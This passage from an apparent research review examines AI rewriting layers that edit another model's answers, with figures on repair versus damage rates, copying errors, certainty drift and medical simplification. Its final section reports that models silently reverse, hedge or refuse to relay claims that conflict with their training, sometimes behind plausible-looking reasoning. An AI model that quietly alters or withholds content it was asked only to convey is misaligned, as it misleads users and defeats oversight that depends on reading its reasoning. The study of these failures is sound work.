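A gate improves the balance between repairs and damage by keeping most sound answers away from the rewriter. In the formula, the repair rate becomes the share of faulty answers the gate catches multiplied by the share of those that the rewriter repairs. The damage rate becomes the share of sound answers the gate flags by mistake multiplied by the share of those that the rewriter damages. If the example rewriter has a gate that catches 80% of faulty answers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, the repair rate falls to 48%, but the damage rate falls to 0.2%, and the break-even point drops to about 0.4%. If 2% of the original answers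 were faulty, the layer would reduce that share to 1.2% with the gate but raise it to 2.8% without it.

This calculation assumes that the rewriter is no more likely to damage a sound answer if the gate has flagged it. But the gate and the rewriter may err on the same answers, and then the gate offers less protection.

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, built a gate on the break-even rule. They tested three open-weight models on questions about company finances and counted the facts a complete answer must state correctly. When a model simply checked and revised its draft, it repaired 8.1% of the missing or wrong facts and damaged 6.7% of the correct ones. At these rates, a check is worthwhile only if more than about 45% of the required facts are missing or wrong. On one of the three test sets, where the models got 63% to 70% of answers right before the check,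 checking made all three models less accurate.

In the system that Guo and colleagues built, the model first inspects its draft without editing it. A gate then estimates how much of the draft is wrong and allows a repair only if the estimate is above the break-even point. The system also specifies where the model should look and limits what it may change. With these measures, the models repaired 14.6% of the missing or wrong facts and damaged 2.1% of the correct ones. The limits on editing mattered more than the gate. On one model and test set, removing the limits lowered accuracy from 35.6% to 27.4%, while removing the gate lowered it to 30.4%.

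Gates can also block useful repairs. In one of Zhang's tests, revising every answer raised a model's accuracy from 56% to 84%, but with a gate it stayed at 56%. In another, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 81% to 72%, while a gate raised it to 86%. An operator should therefore compare a gate with both rewriting everything and rewriting nothing.

Even when a gate correctly identifies which answers need rewriting, the rewriter still has to fix them. In *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026), a gate for a text-classification system picked out 216 doubtful results, of which 90 were wrong. Correcting all 90 without damaging the rest would have raised the system's score by 9.14 points, but the best correcting model raised it by 0.90 points.

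### Weak models correcting strong ones

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) tested how capable a reviewer has to be. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and solved 52. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution, and Gemini could revise each rejected solution once.

The weakest reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B, could solve almost none of the problems. It rejected two solutions and changed no final answers, while roughly doubling token use. A mid-sized model from another company, gpt-oss-20b, raised the score to 64 without making any correct answer wrong. It missed 44% of the wrong solutions, but only one of the 28 it rejected was correct. When Gemini reviewed its own work, it caught more of the errors but also rejected 18 of its 52 correct solutions.

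Gemini kept its original answer in 15 of those 18 cases, so most of the mistakes did no harm. In the other three, it followed the criticism and its answer became wrong. A rewriting layer lacks this protection because the rewriter's text goes to the user and the upstream model cannot reject the changes. If all 18 of Gemini's answers had become wrong, its final score would have been 43, below the 52 it achieved without a reviewer.

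Small models are bad at detecting errors in medical text. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on pairs of clinical notes that differed in one sentence, which was wrong in one note and right in the other. The models processed one note at a time and classified it as correct or containing an error. Random guessing would classify both notes correctly in about 25% of pairs. Thirteen of the 15 models did worse than that on average, and the best scored 28%.

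Many of the models flagged nearly everything. Gemma 3-4B flagged 94% of the faulty notes and 93% of the sound ones, so if it were used as a gate, it would send almost every answer to the rewriter. The models often located the faulty sentence. On one English test set, they had usually cited it as evidence even when they also flagged the correct version of the note. A rewriter with this weakness would be likely to change medical advice that was already sound.

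Ma and colleagues scored models separately on detecting an error and on locating it. On English notes, GPT-4o correctly judged whether a note contained an error 59.6% of the time and found the faulty sentence 34.6% of the time. The best model, Doubao-1.5, scored about 77% on both. Specialised medical models had no consistent advantage in this study, although in Zhang and Beheshti's tests they beat their general-purpose counterparts in four of five comparisons.

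Larger and newer models can do better. Zhang and Beheshti also tried GPT-5 mini, released in 2025, on one of their test sets, and it got 42.3% of pairs right, compared with 24.3% for the best open-weight model. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) found that two doctors were better than the models of that time at both finding and correcting errors, but that comparison is now out of date. The newer results are a warning mainly for operators who want a small, cheap model to correct medical answers. An operator who uses a leading model as the rewriter may avoid the problem but gives up much of the saving.

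### An experiment with unusable replies

A weaker model can often correct the jargon in AI agents' reports. Jiang and colleagues counted an agent's reply as failed if the user could not understand it from what she had already seen, if it was in the wrong language, or if it did not answer her request. A model playing the user, called the reader, judged this. It agreed with the majority of five human annotators on 82% of 300 replies.

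Eight models worked on two research projects and two business projects, and 54% of their 480 replies failed. The failure rate ranged from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82% for Claude Opus 5. Replies that followed long stretches of work failed most often.

The team then chose 256 points at which an agent had replied, 32 for each model, and gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the replies to rewrite, along with the record of the agent's work. The team told it to answer the request first, explain unfamiliar names, use only facts from the record and keep whatever was already correct. The failure rate fell from 0.52 to 0.36. Human annotators compared originals and rewrites at 83 of these points without knowing which was which. The share of annotators who failed a reply was 0.52 for the originals and 0.32 for the rewrites.

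DeepSeek V4 Pro's rewrites reduced the failure rate of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies from 25% to 13%, even though DeepSeek's own original replies failed 47% of the time. DeepSeek did not need Sol's ability to do the work, because the record already contained the results. Rewriting did not lower the failure rate for GLM-5.3, which stayed at 59%.

The rewrites were also more accurate on average. A second model compared each reply with the work record and found that factual errors fell from 0.73 to 0.54 per reply and omissions from 0.68 to 0.59. These averages do not show how many of the errors in the rewrites were new. About one error for every two replies is still a lot for a rewriter that had the full record and was told to use nothing else.

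The 83 pairs give a rough estimate of how often rewriting made a usable reply unusable. The reader model failed 42 of the originals and 31 of the rewrites. In 21 pairs, the original failed and the rewrite passed, so in the other 21 pairs with a failed original, the rewrite failed too. The remaining 10 failed rewrites replaced originals that had passed. Rewriting therefore repaired 21 of the 42 failed originals (50%) and damaged 10 of the 41 that had passed (about 24%).

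At these rates, the rewriter breaks even when about 33% of the original replies fail. It helped overall because half of them were failing. If agents learn to write clearer reports, the same rewriter could start to make them worse overall. The true damage rate may be lower, since the reader disagreed with the human majority on about a fifth of these replies, and some of the 10 counted as damaged could be the reader's mistakes. The rates must also have varied between upstream models, because Sol's replies improved even though only 25% of them had failed.

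### What a rewriter must see

Jiang and colleagues' rewriter could replace a code name with an explanation only because it had the work record. Other faults require other information:

| Fault | What the rewriter needs |
|---|---|
| An insult | The original answer |
| An answer to the wrong question | The user's question |
| A name the user has never seen | The conversation and the work record |
| A wrong dose | The medicine's leaflet or another reliable source |
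| A flawed argument | The question and the ability to redo the reasoning |

A product like Kong's sends the rewriter only the answer, so the rewriter can remove an insult but cannot reliably detect when the answer addresses the wrong question.

A rewriter can also do more damage when it lacks information. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash correct speech transcripts with and without the recording. When it corrected its own transcripts, it introduced errors into 13% to 32% of the error-free ones without the recording and 1% to 3% with it. For transcripts from a separate speech-recognition program, the figures were 4% to 18% and 3% to 7%.

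One medical transcript correctly read "loss of hair". The model, which did not have the recording, changed this to "loss of hearing", which is just as plausible on the page. In another transcript, the speech-recognition program had written oxiconazole, an antifungal drug, as "oxyconosol". The model changed this to "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller. The word was wrong before and after, so the change does not affect the repair or damage rate. But a doctor would be less likely to question a real drug name than a misspelled one.

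The two conditions used different instructions, so the recording may not account for the whole effect. However, the text-only instructions were stricter about leaving text unchanged, which should have reduced damage in that condition. A second model, Voxtral, rarely edited anything without the recording and did not consistently do less damage with it. The recording also made Gemini more cautious about editing its own transcripts, so it left some errors in place, including a misspelled drug name that it had corrected when given only the text.

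The more information a rewriter is given, the more it has to read and interpret. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, an agent's working context could reach 60,000 tokens before the agent had to summarise it, and a rewriter that checks replies against such a record has to read it for every reply. In the pharmacy example, a rewriter that can catch a wrong dose needs the customer's question, the leaflet and enough skill to interpret both, so it could have answered the question itself.

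## Errors added in copying and rephrasing

A rewriter can accidentally add errors to a sound answer while copying or rephrasing it. The next section covers claims that the rewriter changes because they conflict with what it learned in training.

### Why untouched text changes

Most rewriters regenerate the whole answer, including the parts that need no changes. At each step, the model estimates the probability of every possible next token from its instructions, the original answer and the new text so far, and the system picks one. Copying "24 hours" therefore means predicting "24" and then "hours". These predictions are nearly always right because the model can look back at the original, but nothing in the process forces the new text to match it.

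The chance of a slip grows with the length of the answer. If a model has a chance *ε* of miscopying each token, independently of the others, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a rewriting layer makes one error per 10,000 tokens, about 3% of 300-token answers would contain an error. This is only a rough estimate because it assumes that errors are independent, which real errors are not.

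Rephrasing is riskier than copying because the new words often mean something slightly different. Models also rephrase when they don't need to. Before its training, Meta's rewriter copied a safe passage exactly only about one time in ten.

### Kinds of error

The pharmacy's upstream model wrote "do not take more than four tablets in 24 hours unless a doctor has told you to". These invented rewrites each get something wrong:

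| Error | Faulty displayed answer | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | "You can take up to 4 tablets. Only take more if a doctor has told you to." | The customer takes four, then four more that evening |
| Altered number | "You can take up to 4 tablets in 12 hours." | She takes eight in a day |
| Lost certainty | "Try not to take more than 4 tablets in 24 hours." | She treats the limit as a suggestion |
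| Added certainty | "Taking 4 tablets in 24 hours is safe." | She ignores a bad reaction |
| Added content | "Take 1 tablet every 3 hours, up to 4 in 24 hours." | She follows a schedule that is not in the leaflet |
| Changed stance | "If the pain is bad, don't worry about taking 4 tablets in 24 hours." | She takes the maximum when two would have done |

One edit can fall under several of these headings. The altered-number example also drops the exception for people whose doctor has told them to take more. Where to draw the line between an error and an acceptable change is a matter of judgement. The correct rewrite turns a prohibition into a permission ("You can take up to 4 tablets in 24 hours"), but most people would accept it because it keeps the limit, the period and, in its second sentence, the exception.

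All six faulty answers read smoothly, so the customer would have no reason to suspect them. The same was true of the medical transcript in which "loss of hair" became "loss of hearing".

### Damage to long documents

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, Microsoft Research, 2026) measures how much of a document survives repeated editing. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each test pairs an edit with its inverse. In one test, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into a single ledger in date order in a fresh session.

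A perfect editor would end up with the ledger it started with, so the researchers could score a model without writing reference answers. For each field, they built a program that splits a document into parts and compares the parts before and after editing. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score, and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but changing it to 0.2 kg doesn't lower it.

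The team ran 19 models through ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. The best three had these results, where a large error is a loss of at least 10 points in one round trip:

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a large error within 2 edits | Runs with a large error within 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 13.7% | 49.7% |
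| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 13.9% | 55.2% |

On average across all 19 models, documents had lost half their content by the end. GPT-5 Nano, the weakest, scored 30.3% after two edits. However, 17 of the models handled Python code without loss.

The average scores fall smoothly, but the losses in individual documents are uneven. In most round trips the document came back almost perfect, while in a few it lost 10 to 30 points or more. These large errors account for about 80% of the damage, and an operator who checks only a handful of edits could easily miss them.

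Weak models did most of their damage by dropping content, while the leading models did most of theirs by keeping content but getting it wrong. Wrong content is probably harder for a reader to notice than missing content, since a wrong figure leaves no gap in a table.

Laban and colleagues also gave four of OpenAI's models tools for reading and writing files and running code, which would let a model change one line without rewriting the rest. All four did worse with the tools, and GPT-5.4's final score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The tools were basic, and the models still often wrote out whole files, so the experiment is weak evidence about how a system that limits a model to small edits would perform.

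### What this means for a single light edit

The figures for 20 edits do not apply to most rewriting layers, which edit each answer once. Even the figures for two edits are hard to convert into a figure for one, because a round trip does not show which of its two edits caused the loss.

The tasks were also harder than most rewriting. The documents were usually 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and the model received another 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related but irrelevant material. Many edits required splitting, merging or sorting a whole document, which caused more errors than local changes. With documents of about 1,000 tokens, which is still longer than many chat answers, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3% after two edits and 91.4% after 20.

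In another respect, the benchmark may be too easy. Every edit has to be reversible, which excludes changes of style and most simplification. These are among the most common tasks for a rewriter, and they give the model more freedom to change the meaning. An operator therefore can't get its own rewriter's damage rate from DELEGATE-52. The benchmark is better evidence for the pattern of damage, in which a strong model can preserve nearly everything in most documents and badly damage a few.

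The leading companies have released stronger models since the paper came out in April 2026, and these probably do better. GPT-4o kept 14.7% after 20 edits, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, kept 71.5%.

### Why general comparisons miss the damage

An operator could try to catch these errors by automatically comparing each displayed answer with its original. Laban and colleagues tested several general comparison methods on 9,851 edited documents, judging them against scores from their own specialised programs.

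The best method was to have GPT-5.4 rate the two versions' similarity in meaning from 0 to 100. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the specialised scores, where 1 would mean that both put the documents in the same order. Some documents are easy to judge because half the text is missing. Among documents whose length changed by no more than 20%, the correlation dropped to 0.47, so the ratings accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in damage.

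Damaged documents still looked much like the originals, so the model judges tended to score them too highly, as did methods that convert each text to a list of numbers representing its meaning. Methods that count matching characters or words often scored harmless rewording too low. In the pharmacy example, changing "4 tablets" to "14 tablets" adds one character, so a character count would rate this error as a smaller change than the correct plain-language version.

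A model judge may do better with a narrower question. Checking only for changed doses is easier than giving one overall rating to a document of several thousand tokens, as GPT-5.4 had to do.

### Lost and added certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, used a narrow question of this kind to study certainty. They had five models rewrite sentences and then asked another model, GPT-5.4 mini, which version expressed the main finding with more certainty. If *c*(*x*) is the certainty that a text *x* expresses, the change from an original *x*<sub>o</sub> to a rewrite *x*<sub>M</sub> is

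*δ* = *c*(*x*<sub>M</sub>) − *c*(*x*<sub>o</sub>)

The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a change only if it chose the same version both times. The share of rewrites where *δ* was not zero varied by task:

| Source sentence | Task | Rewrites with changed certainty |
|---|---|---|
| A scientific finding | Paraphrase | 37.5% to 64.0% |
| A scientific finding | Report it as newspaper journalism | 44.3% to 75.3% |
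| An observation from a chest X-ray report | Paraphrase | 24.3% to 38.3% |
| An observation from a chest X-ray report | Simplify for a patient | 12.5% to 26.8% |

The last row is the closest to the pharmacy's rewriter. Some of the changes are slight, and the 129 people who judged 240 of the pairs often disagreed with each other, but the judge model matched the group's average opinion better than a typical member did. The researchers made sure that at least half the X-ray sentences contained a word expressing doubt, such as "suggests", so the rates would probably be lower for text with fewer such words.

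The changes usually increased certainty. On the X-ray sentences, four of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 3 times as often as they lowered it, while the fifth, Llama 3.3, lowered it more often. One report listed a chronic lung disease among the possible explanations for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. Qwen3's paraphrase attributed the space to the disease. A doctor who relied on that version might start treating the wrong illness.

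Using a larger model would not reliably prevent these errors. When paraphrasing X-ray sentences, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 29.1% of them, and the much larger Claude Opus 4.7 changed 27.4%. GPT-5.4 mini changed 11.1%, while the full GPT-5.4 changed 19.0%.

Instructions help somewhat. On the scientific sentences, Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. The average share of rewrites that changed the level of certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news reports. The instruction about certainty also made increases and decreases roughly equal.

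Setting the temperature to zero increased the rate of changed certainty by 9% to 20%. Rasa recommends a lower temperature to stop its rephraser from altering approved replies. A lower temperature may reduce other kinds of change, but it can't be relied on to preserve the "may" in a warning about side effects.

Repeated rewriting can push a text further in the same direction. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences about X-rays, 20% expressed more certainty after one paraphrase and 40% after five. An operator that passes text through separate models for safety, plain language and tone could see a smaller version of this effect.

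The rates were much lower when models rewrote whole X-ray reports, at 2% to 5% of sentences. If the changes were independent, 18% to 40% of ten-sentence reports would still contain at least one. The team has not checked these results against human judgements as thoroughly as those for single sentences. For abstracts of academic papers, the rates were 15% to 25% of claims.

Published science may show the same trend. *SciZoom* (2026) compared abstracts of machine-learning papers from before and after language models became common. The use of words such as "may" and "suggest" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while that of assertive words such as "demonstrate" hardly changed. Researchers polishing their abstracts with language models would produce this pattern, but the field's habits could also have changed for other reasons.

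### Changed stance

Stance is the attitude an answer expresses towards the user and her question. Replies to a worried customer can contain the same facts whether the advice is to stop taking the tablets or not to worry.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) sorts advice into five "personas". A Healer comforts people and a Stoic challenges them, but both help people face their situation and make their own decisions. An Enabler comforts people without helping them do either. A Doomer is harsh and offers no way forward. A Technician gives neutral, practical help.

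People vary their stance with the situation much more than models do. The researchers compared human replies to 1,280 situations posted on Reddit with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A judge model classified 46.2% of the human replies as Healer, compared with 91.3% to 99.8% of the AI replies, depending on the model. Using a different judge changed the size of this gap but not its direction.

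The researchers then trained three versions of a small model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, to imitate human advice. The replies became more varied, but support often turned into enabling and challenge into cynicism. When the person wrote a Stoic reply, 57% to 68% of the trained versions' replies were Doomer. When the person wrote a Healer reply, 27% to 31% were Enabler, compared with 12.5% before this training. An operator that trained a tone rewriter on its staff's replies could have the same problem.

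These models were writing advice rather than editing it, so the figures don't measure how often rewriting damages an answer. A rewriter has the original answer to follow, which may help it keep the same stance. If the stance does shift, it may well shift towards reassurance. In a medicines chatbot, such a rewriter could soften a warning while keeping every fact in it.

Instructions may help a rewriter keep the stance of the original. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) examined how models rewrite personal stories. Models with general instructions reduced the share of clauses that narrate events by 0.31 standard deviations. When they were instructed to preserve the writer's voice, the change was only 0.01 standard deviations. This share is only one measure of a narrator's stance, and it is much narrower than persona.

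A model asked to fix only the grammar can still change the argument. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student wrote that "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons, perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, instructed to edit only the grammar, changed this to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, America is not ready". The edit removed "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, so the reason no longer supports the conclusion.

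The same edit added that the country could adopt the cars once it can do so efficiently. The models had also received an expert's comments on each essay, so they may have been responding to those comments as well as fixing the grammar. A rewriter in a product could face a similar conflict if its operator asks for a better answer in one line of the instructions and no changes to the content in another.

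### Added content

Some models add content much more often than others when they rewrite text. *PersonaFactory* (2026) had models rewrite users' questions in different styles, then used another model to compare each rewrite with the original. Even with no character to imitate, Ministral-3-14B added content to 8.9% of messages, while Gemma-4-31B added none. When Gemma was given an imaginary user's background, it added content to 1.5%. This small increase suggests that giving a rewriter a brand personality may lead it to add facts as well as change the style.

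Added content can also be useful. A plain-language version of a medical text often has to explain a term that the original did not. The rewriter needs some freedom to add such explanations, but that freedom also allows it to add mistakes.

### Summaries and plain-language medical text

A model's summary can read better than a person's but be less accurate, and models are still worse than people at choosing what to keep. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had people compare human summaries with those of five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On a sample of 120 texts, the human summaries won 68% of comparisons for faithfulness to the source and 71% for informativeness, but only 42% for coherence.

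In the same experiment, asking each model to correct its draft against the source helped a little. The human summaries' win rate fell to 64% for faithfulness and 69% for informativeness. The paper's discussion describes these changes as declines in quality, but a lower human win rate means that the models' summaries came slightly closer to the human ones. The models' summaries also became less concise, with the human win rate for conciseness rising from 49% to 56%. With only 120 texts, differences this small may not be reliable.

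The best evidence on medical simplification comes from reports on scans. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies covering 12,922 simplified reports. Patients and other lay readers rated their understanding of the originals at 2.16 out of 5 on average, and of the simplified versions at 4.04.

Across the 13 studies with usable figures, an estimated 7.2% of simplified reports contained at least one error, such as wrong, missing or invented information. The simple count is lower (353 of 7,774 reports, or 4.5%) because the method of combining studies gives small ones more weight than their size alone would. The estimate for clinically significant errors was 0.9% (38 of 4,037 reports), based on only two studies.

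The errors that matter most to patients are therefore much rarer than errors in general. At this rate, though, an operator that simplified 10,000 reports a month would still send out about 90 with a serious error. Short answers about tablets might have fewer errors because they contain less information, or they might have more if users ask about unusual cases.

These figures are only a rough guide to current products, because results varied greatly between studies, most of the models were old, and none of the studies covered real-world use. Clinicians rated GPT-4's simplified reports at 4.77 out of 5 for accuracy and GPT-3.5's at 4.09, so newer models may well make fewer errors.

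The error rate also depends on the model's instructions and on what counts as an error. In *Development, optimization, and preliminary evaluation of a novel artificial intelligence tool*, two radiologists judged simplified findings accurate 85% of the time. The model was told to "interpret" each finding at a fifth-grade reading level, which may have given it more freedom than a request to simplify. *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* notes that very complex originals may require a trade-off between readability and keeping critical information. Its simplified summaries were easier to read but longer.

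Readers' approval is a poor test of whether a rewrite kept the original content. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers preferred the simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements, but experts had to edit the simplified texts to preserve their scientific meaning. The radiology studies that Alabed and colleagues reviewed mostly asked patients how well they felt they understood a report, so a patient could honestly give a clear but wrong version the highest rating.

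## When the rewriter disagrees with the answer

A rewriter can also change a claim because the claim conflicts with what the rewriter learned in training. This is a silent override if the reader isn't told about the change. Unlike copying errors, which can change a text in any direction, an override moves it towards what the rewriter learned to treat as true or safe.

Suppose a pregnant customer asks a pharmacy's chatbot whether to stop taking aspirin. She has read that pregnant women should avoid it, but her specialist has prescribed a low daily dose to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication. The model correctly answers, "Keep taking the low-dose aspirin your specialist prescribed. It lowers your risk of pre-eclampsia." The rewriter only has to put this into plain language, but it has learned the general warning much better than the exception, so it changes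 the answer to "Do not take aspirin while you are pregnant." This matches what the customer had read, so she has little reason to doubt it. If she follows it, she loses the aspirin's protection against pre-eclampsia.

### The forms an override takes

An override can be much milder than this reversal. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, sorted models' reports of documents into eight kinds. One is a plain, faithful report. The other seven might look like this in the aspirin example:

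| Form | Displayed answer |
|---|---|
| Separate disclaimer | "Keep taking the low-dose aspirin your specialist prescribed. It lowers your risk of pre-eclampsia. [Note: this differs from the general advice to avoid aspirin in pregnancy.]" |
| Hedging | "Your specialist believes that low-dose aspirin may help." |
| Loaded wording | "Your specialist prescribed aspirin on the unproven theory that it prevents pre-eclampsia." |
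| Added correction | "Your specialist prescribed low-dose aspirin. However, aspirin is not safe in pregnancy." |
| Reframing | "In a hypothetical case, a specialist might prescribe aspirin in pregnancy." |
| Refusal | "I can't help with questions about medicines in pregnancy." |
| Silent reversal | "Do not take aspirin while you are pregnant." |

The researchers count the disclaimer as faithful because it leaves the claim intact and states the disagreement openly. They count the other six as unfaithful, including refusal, although it at least lets the reader know that something is missing.

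Someone who has the source document can check a report against it, but the pharmacy's customer never sees the original answer. She may therefore miss even an override that would be obvious if she could compare the two versions. She would notice that the added correction contradicts the sentence before it, but she could not tell that a second model wrote the correction.

### How training can cause it

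Companies train chat models to avoid spreading dangerous or prejudiced claims. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. If the better answers usually challenge false claims, the model may learn to challenge them even when its task is only to report what a text says.

To test for this, Zahraei and colleagues wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for one claim. Each document presented its claim as the conclusion of a large study. In one pair, the first version says babies should sleep on their backs to reduce the risk of sudden death, and the second says they should sleep on their stomachs. The models summarised each version in one sentence, and another model judged whether the summary was faithful. On 100 test items, this judge always agreed with the majority of five human annotators.

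The main measure is the difference between two percentages:

gap = faithfulness on agreeable claims − faithfulness on disagreeable claims

A claim is agreeable if it fits what the model learned in training. A careless model would make mistakes about equally often on both versions, so the gap between its error rates would be close to zero.

The team tested 22 checkpoints (saved versions of models), some from partway through training. All summarised at least 94% of the agreeable claims faithfully, so they were capable of the task. Their gaps ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap averaged 30.7 points on safety topics (including health, science and prejudice), 16.8 on plain facts and mathematics, and about zero on contested questions, where the models had no firm view.

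Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but it refused to summarise 46.6% of the disagreeable safety documents and reversed only 1.3%. GPT-4o had a smaller gap, 20.5 points, but reversed 14.5% of them. A larger gap therefore doesn't mean that a model misleads readers more often, and an operator worried about silent override should also look at how the model fails. The topic matters too, as Claude was faithful to 87.5% of the documents with false claims about health or science but only 25.2% of those with prejudiced claims about groups of people.

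For four models, the researchers had checkpoints from three stages of training. First the model imitates example answers, then it goes through preference training, and finally it practises tasks whose answers a program can check. The gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Model | After imitation | After preference training | After final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3, 8 billion parameters | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
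| Tulu-3, 70 billion | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3, 7 billion | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3, 32 billion | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

Preference training at least doubled every gap and changed how the models failed. On safety topics, the larger Tulu-3 faithfully reported 90.9% of disagreeable claims before preference training and 36.3% after it. Silent reversals rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. Reversals, the failure readers are least likely to notice, therefore account for about three-quarters of the drop in faithful reporting.

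Fully trained larger models also had bigger gaps than smaller ones in the same family. Llama-3.1's gap was 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 with 70 billion. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that larger models hold firmer beliefs and detect conflicts better. But size doesn't fully explain the gap, since DeepSeek-V3 is much larger than either Llama model and had a gap of 15.8 points.

This complicates the choice of a rewriter. A larger model is more likely to have learned that doctors prescribe aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, so the original answer may not conflict with what it has learned. If the answer does conflict, a larger model may be more likely to change the advice. The study does not show which effect would matter more, because the claims it used to test disagreement were meant to be false rather than true but unusual.

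Safety training explains only part of the problem. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model without the safety-related examples, the gap on safety topics fell by less than a fifth, from 40.4 to 32.9 points. The gap on facts and mathematics grew from 20.8 to 25.0. A rewriter with little safety training could still "correct" a claim just because it conflicts with what the rewriter has learned.

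Training scores may also do little to reward faithful reporting of false claims. Zahraei and colleagues tested the Tulu-3 reward model, which scores answers as a stand-in for human raters, on pairs of faithful and unfaithful responses. It scored the faithful response higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions, but in only 50% of pairs on false health claims and 23.1% on simple factual errors. These responses came from templates. A second test used real model outputs, and neither kind of response scored clearly higher on safety topics.

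### Reasoning that looks responsible

When Zahraei and colleagues told the models to write out their reasoning before answering, as many models do, the gap grew for 17 of the 22 checkpoints. The larger Llama's gap rose from 26.1 to 40.7 points.

Claude's gap stayed at about 32 points, but only because its faithfulness fell on both kinds of claim, to 10.3% for disagreeable claims and 42.4% for agreeable ones. It often treated documents as fabrications or thought experiments even when their claims were true. This is the study's closest result to the aspirin case. However, the documents described large studies without giving any data, which may have made them look suspicious.

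The researchers also classified the reasoning of three models on the disagreeable documents. In 65.1% of cases, Claude's reasoning justified not reporting the document's claim on the grounds that the document was untrustworthy. GPT-4o's reasoning was faithful in 74.3% of cases, but in 13.4% it discussed matters such as the document's structure without mentioning that the summary would change the claim.

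Reasoning like Claude's can look responsible to someone reading it. In the aspirin example, the rewriter might reason that aspirin can be dangerous in pregnancy, that the customer is pregnant, and that the safest advice is to avoid it. To recognise the fault, the reader would have to know that the rewriter's task was only to simplify the answer and that the specialist's advice was sound. This is one weakness of monitoring a model by reading its reasoning.

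### From documents to live rewriters

Zahraei and colleagues tested four tasks on the same documents, which were summarizing, answering a question, labelling whether the document supports a claim, and extracting the document's conclusion. They did not test conversation, translation or live rewriters. Rewriters run on the same kinds of model and do similar work, so silent override is likely to affect them too, but the study does not measure how often.

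The extraction test is probably the closest to light editing, because its instructions were to state the conclusion exactly as it appeared in the document. Most open models had small gaps. The larger Llama-3.1 had a gap of 2.5 points, and the larger Gemma-3 was slightly more faithful to the disagreeable claims. Claude's gap was 45.4 points, the largest in the study. A strict instruction to copy may therefore work well with one model and fail with another.

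Paraphrasing is even closer to a rewriter's usual job. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase 23,347 sentences containing slurs or other sensitive expressions, three times each, without asking it to tone anything down. It refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests. Language experts then rated a sample without knowing which sentences were paraphrases. Of the sentences they rated taboo, only 15.6% were still taboo after paraphrasing, and 51.6% had become merely informal.

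Much of this softening changes the tone but not the claim, and many operators would welcome it. But it would be harmful in an answer that quotes an abusive message to help a user decide whether to report it, because the user would be judging a milder message than the one she received.

Overrides also seem to be milder in ordinary writing than in the study's formal documents. Zahraei and colleagues had seven models summarise 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. Between 37.2% and 45.7% of the summaries were unfaithful, depending on the model. Most of these softened the claim, and only 2 of 4,592 responses (including a second run with written reasoning) silently reversed it. The researchers suggest that people state claims less forcefully in informal posts, so the models resist them less.

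These percentages may include changes unrelated to disagreement. The posts had no agreeable versions to compare them with, and Belem and colleagues found that models often change the certainty of harmless text. Here too, written reasoning helped, reducing the average share of unfaithful summaries from 40.9% to 30.5%.

In other tests, models have accepted claims they should have questioned. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, took questions about clinical trials and replaced the real treatment with a nonsense word, an unsuitable drug, a household object or a poison. Nine models mostly accepted the altered evidence and answered as though the treatment were real. Even when prompted to be sceptical, each model chose "uncertain" at most 13 percentage points more often than it did for the real treatments. A rewriter might therefore pass on a dangerous claim in one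 answer and override sound advice in another.

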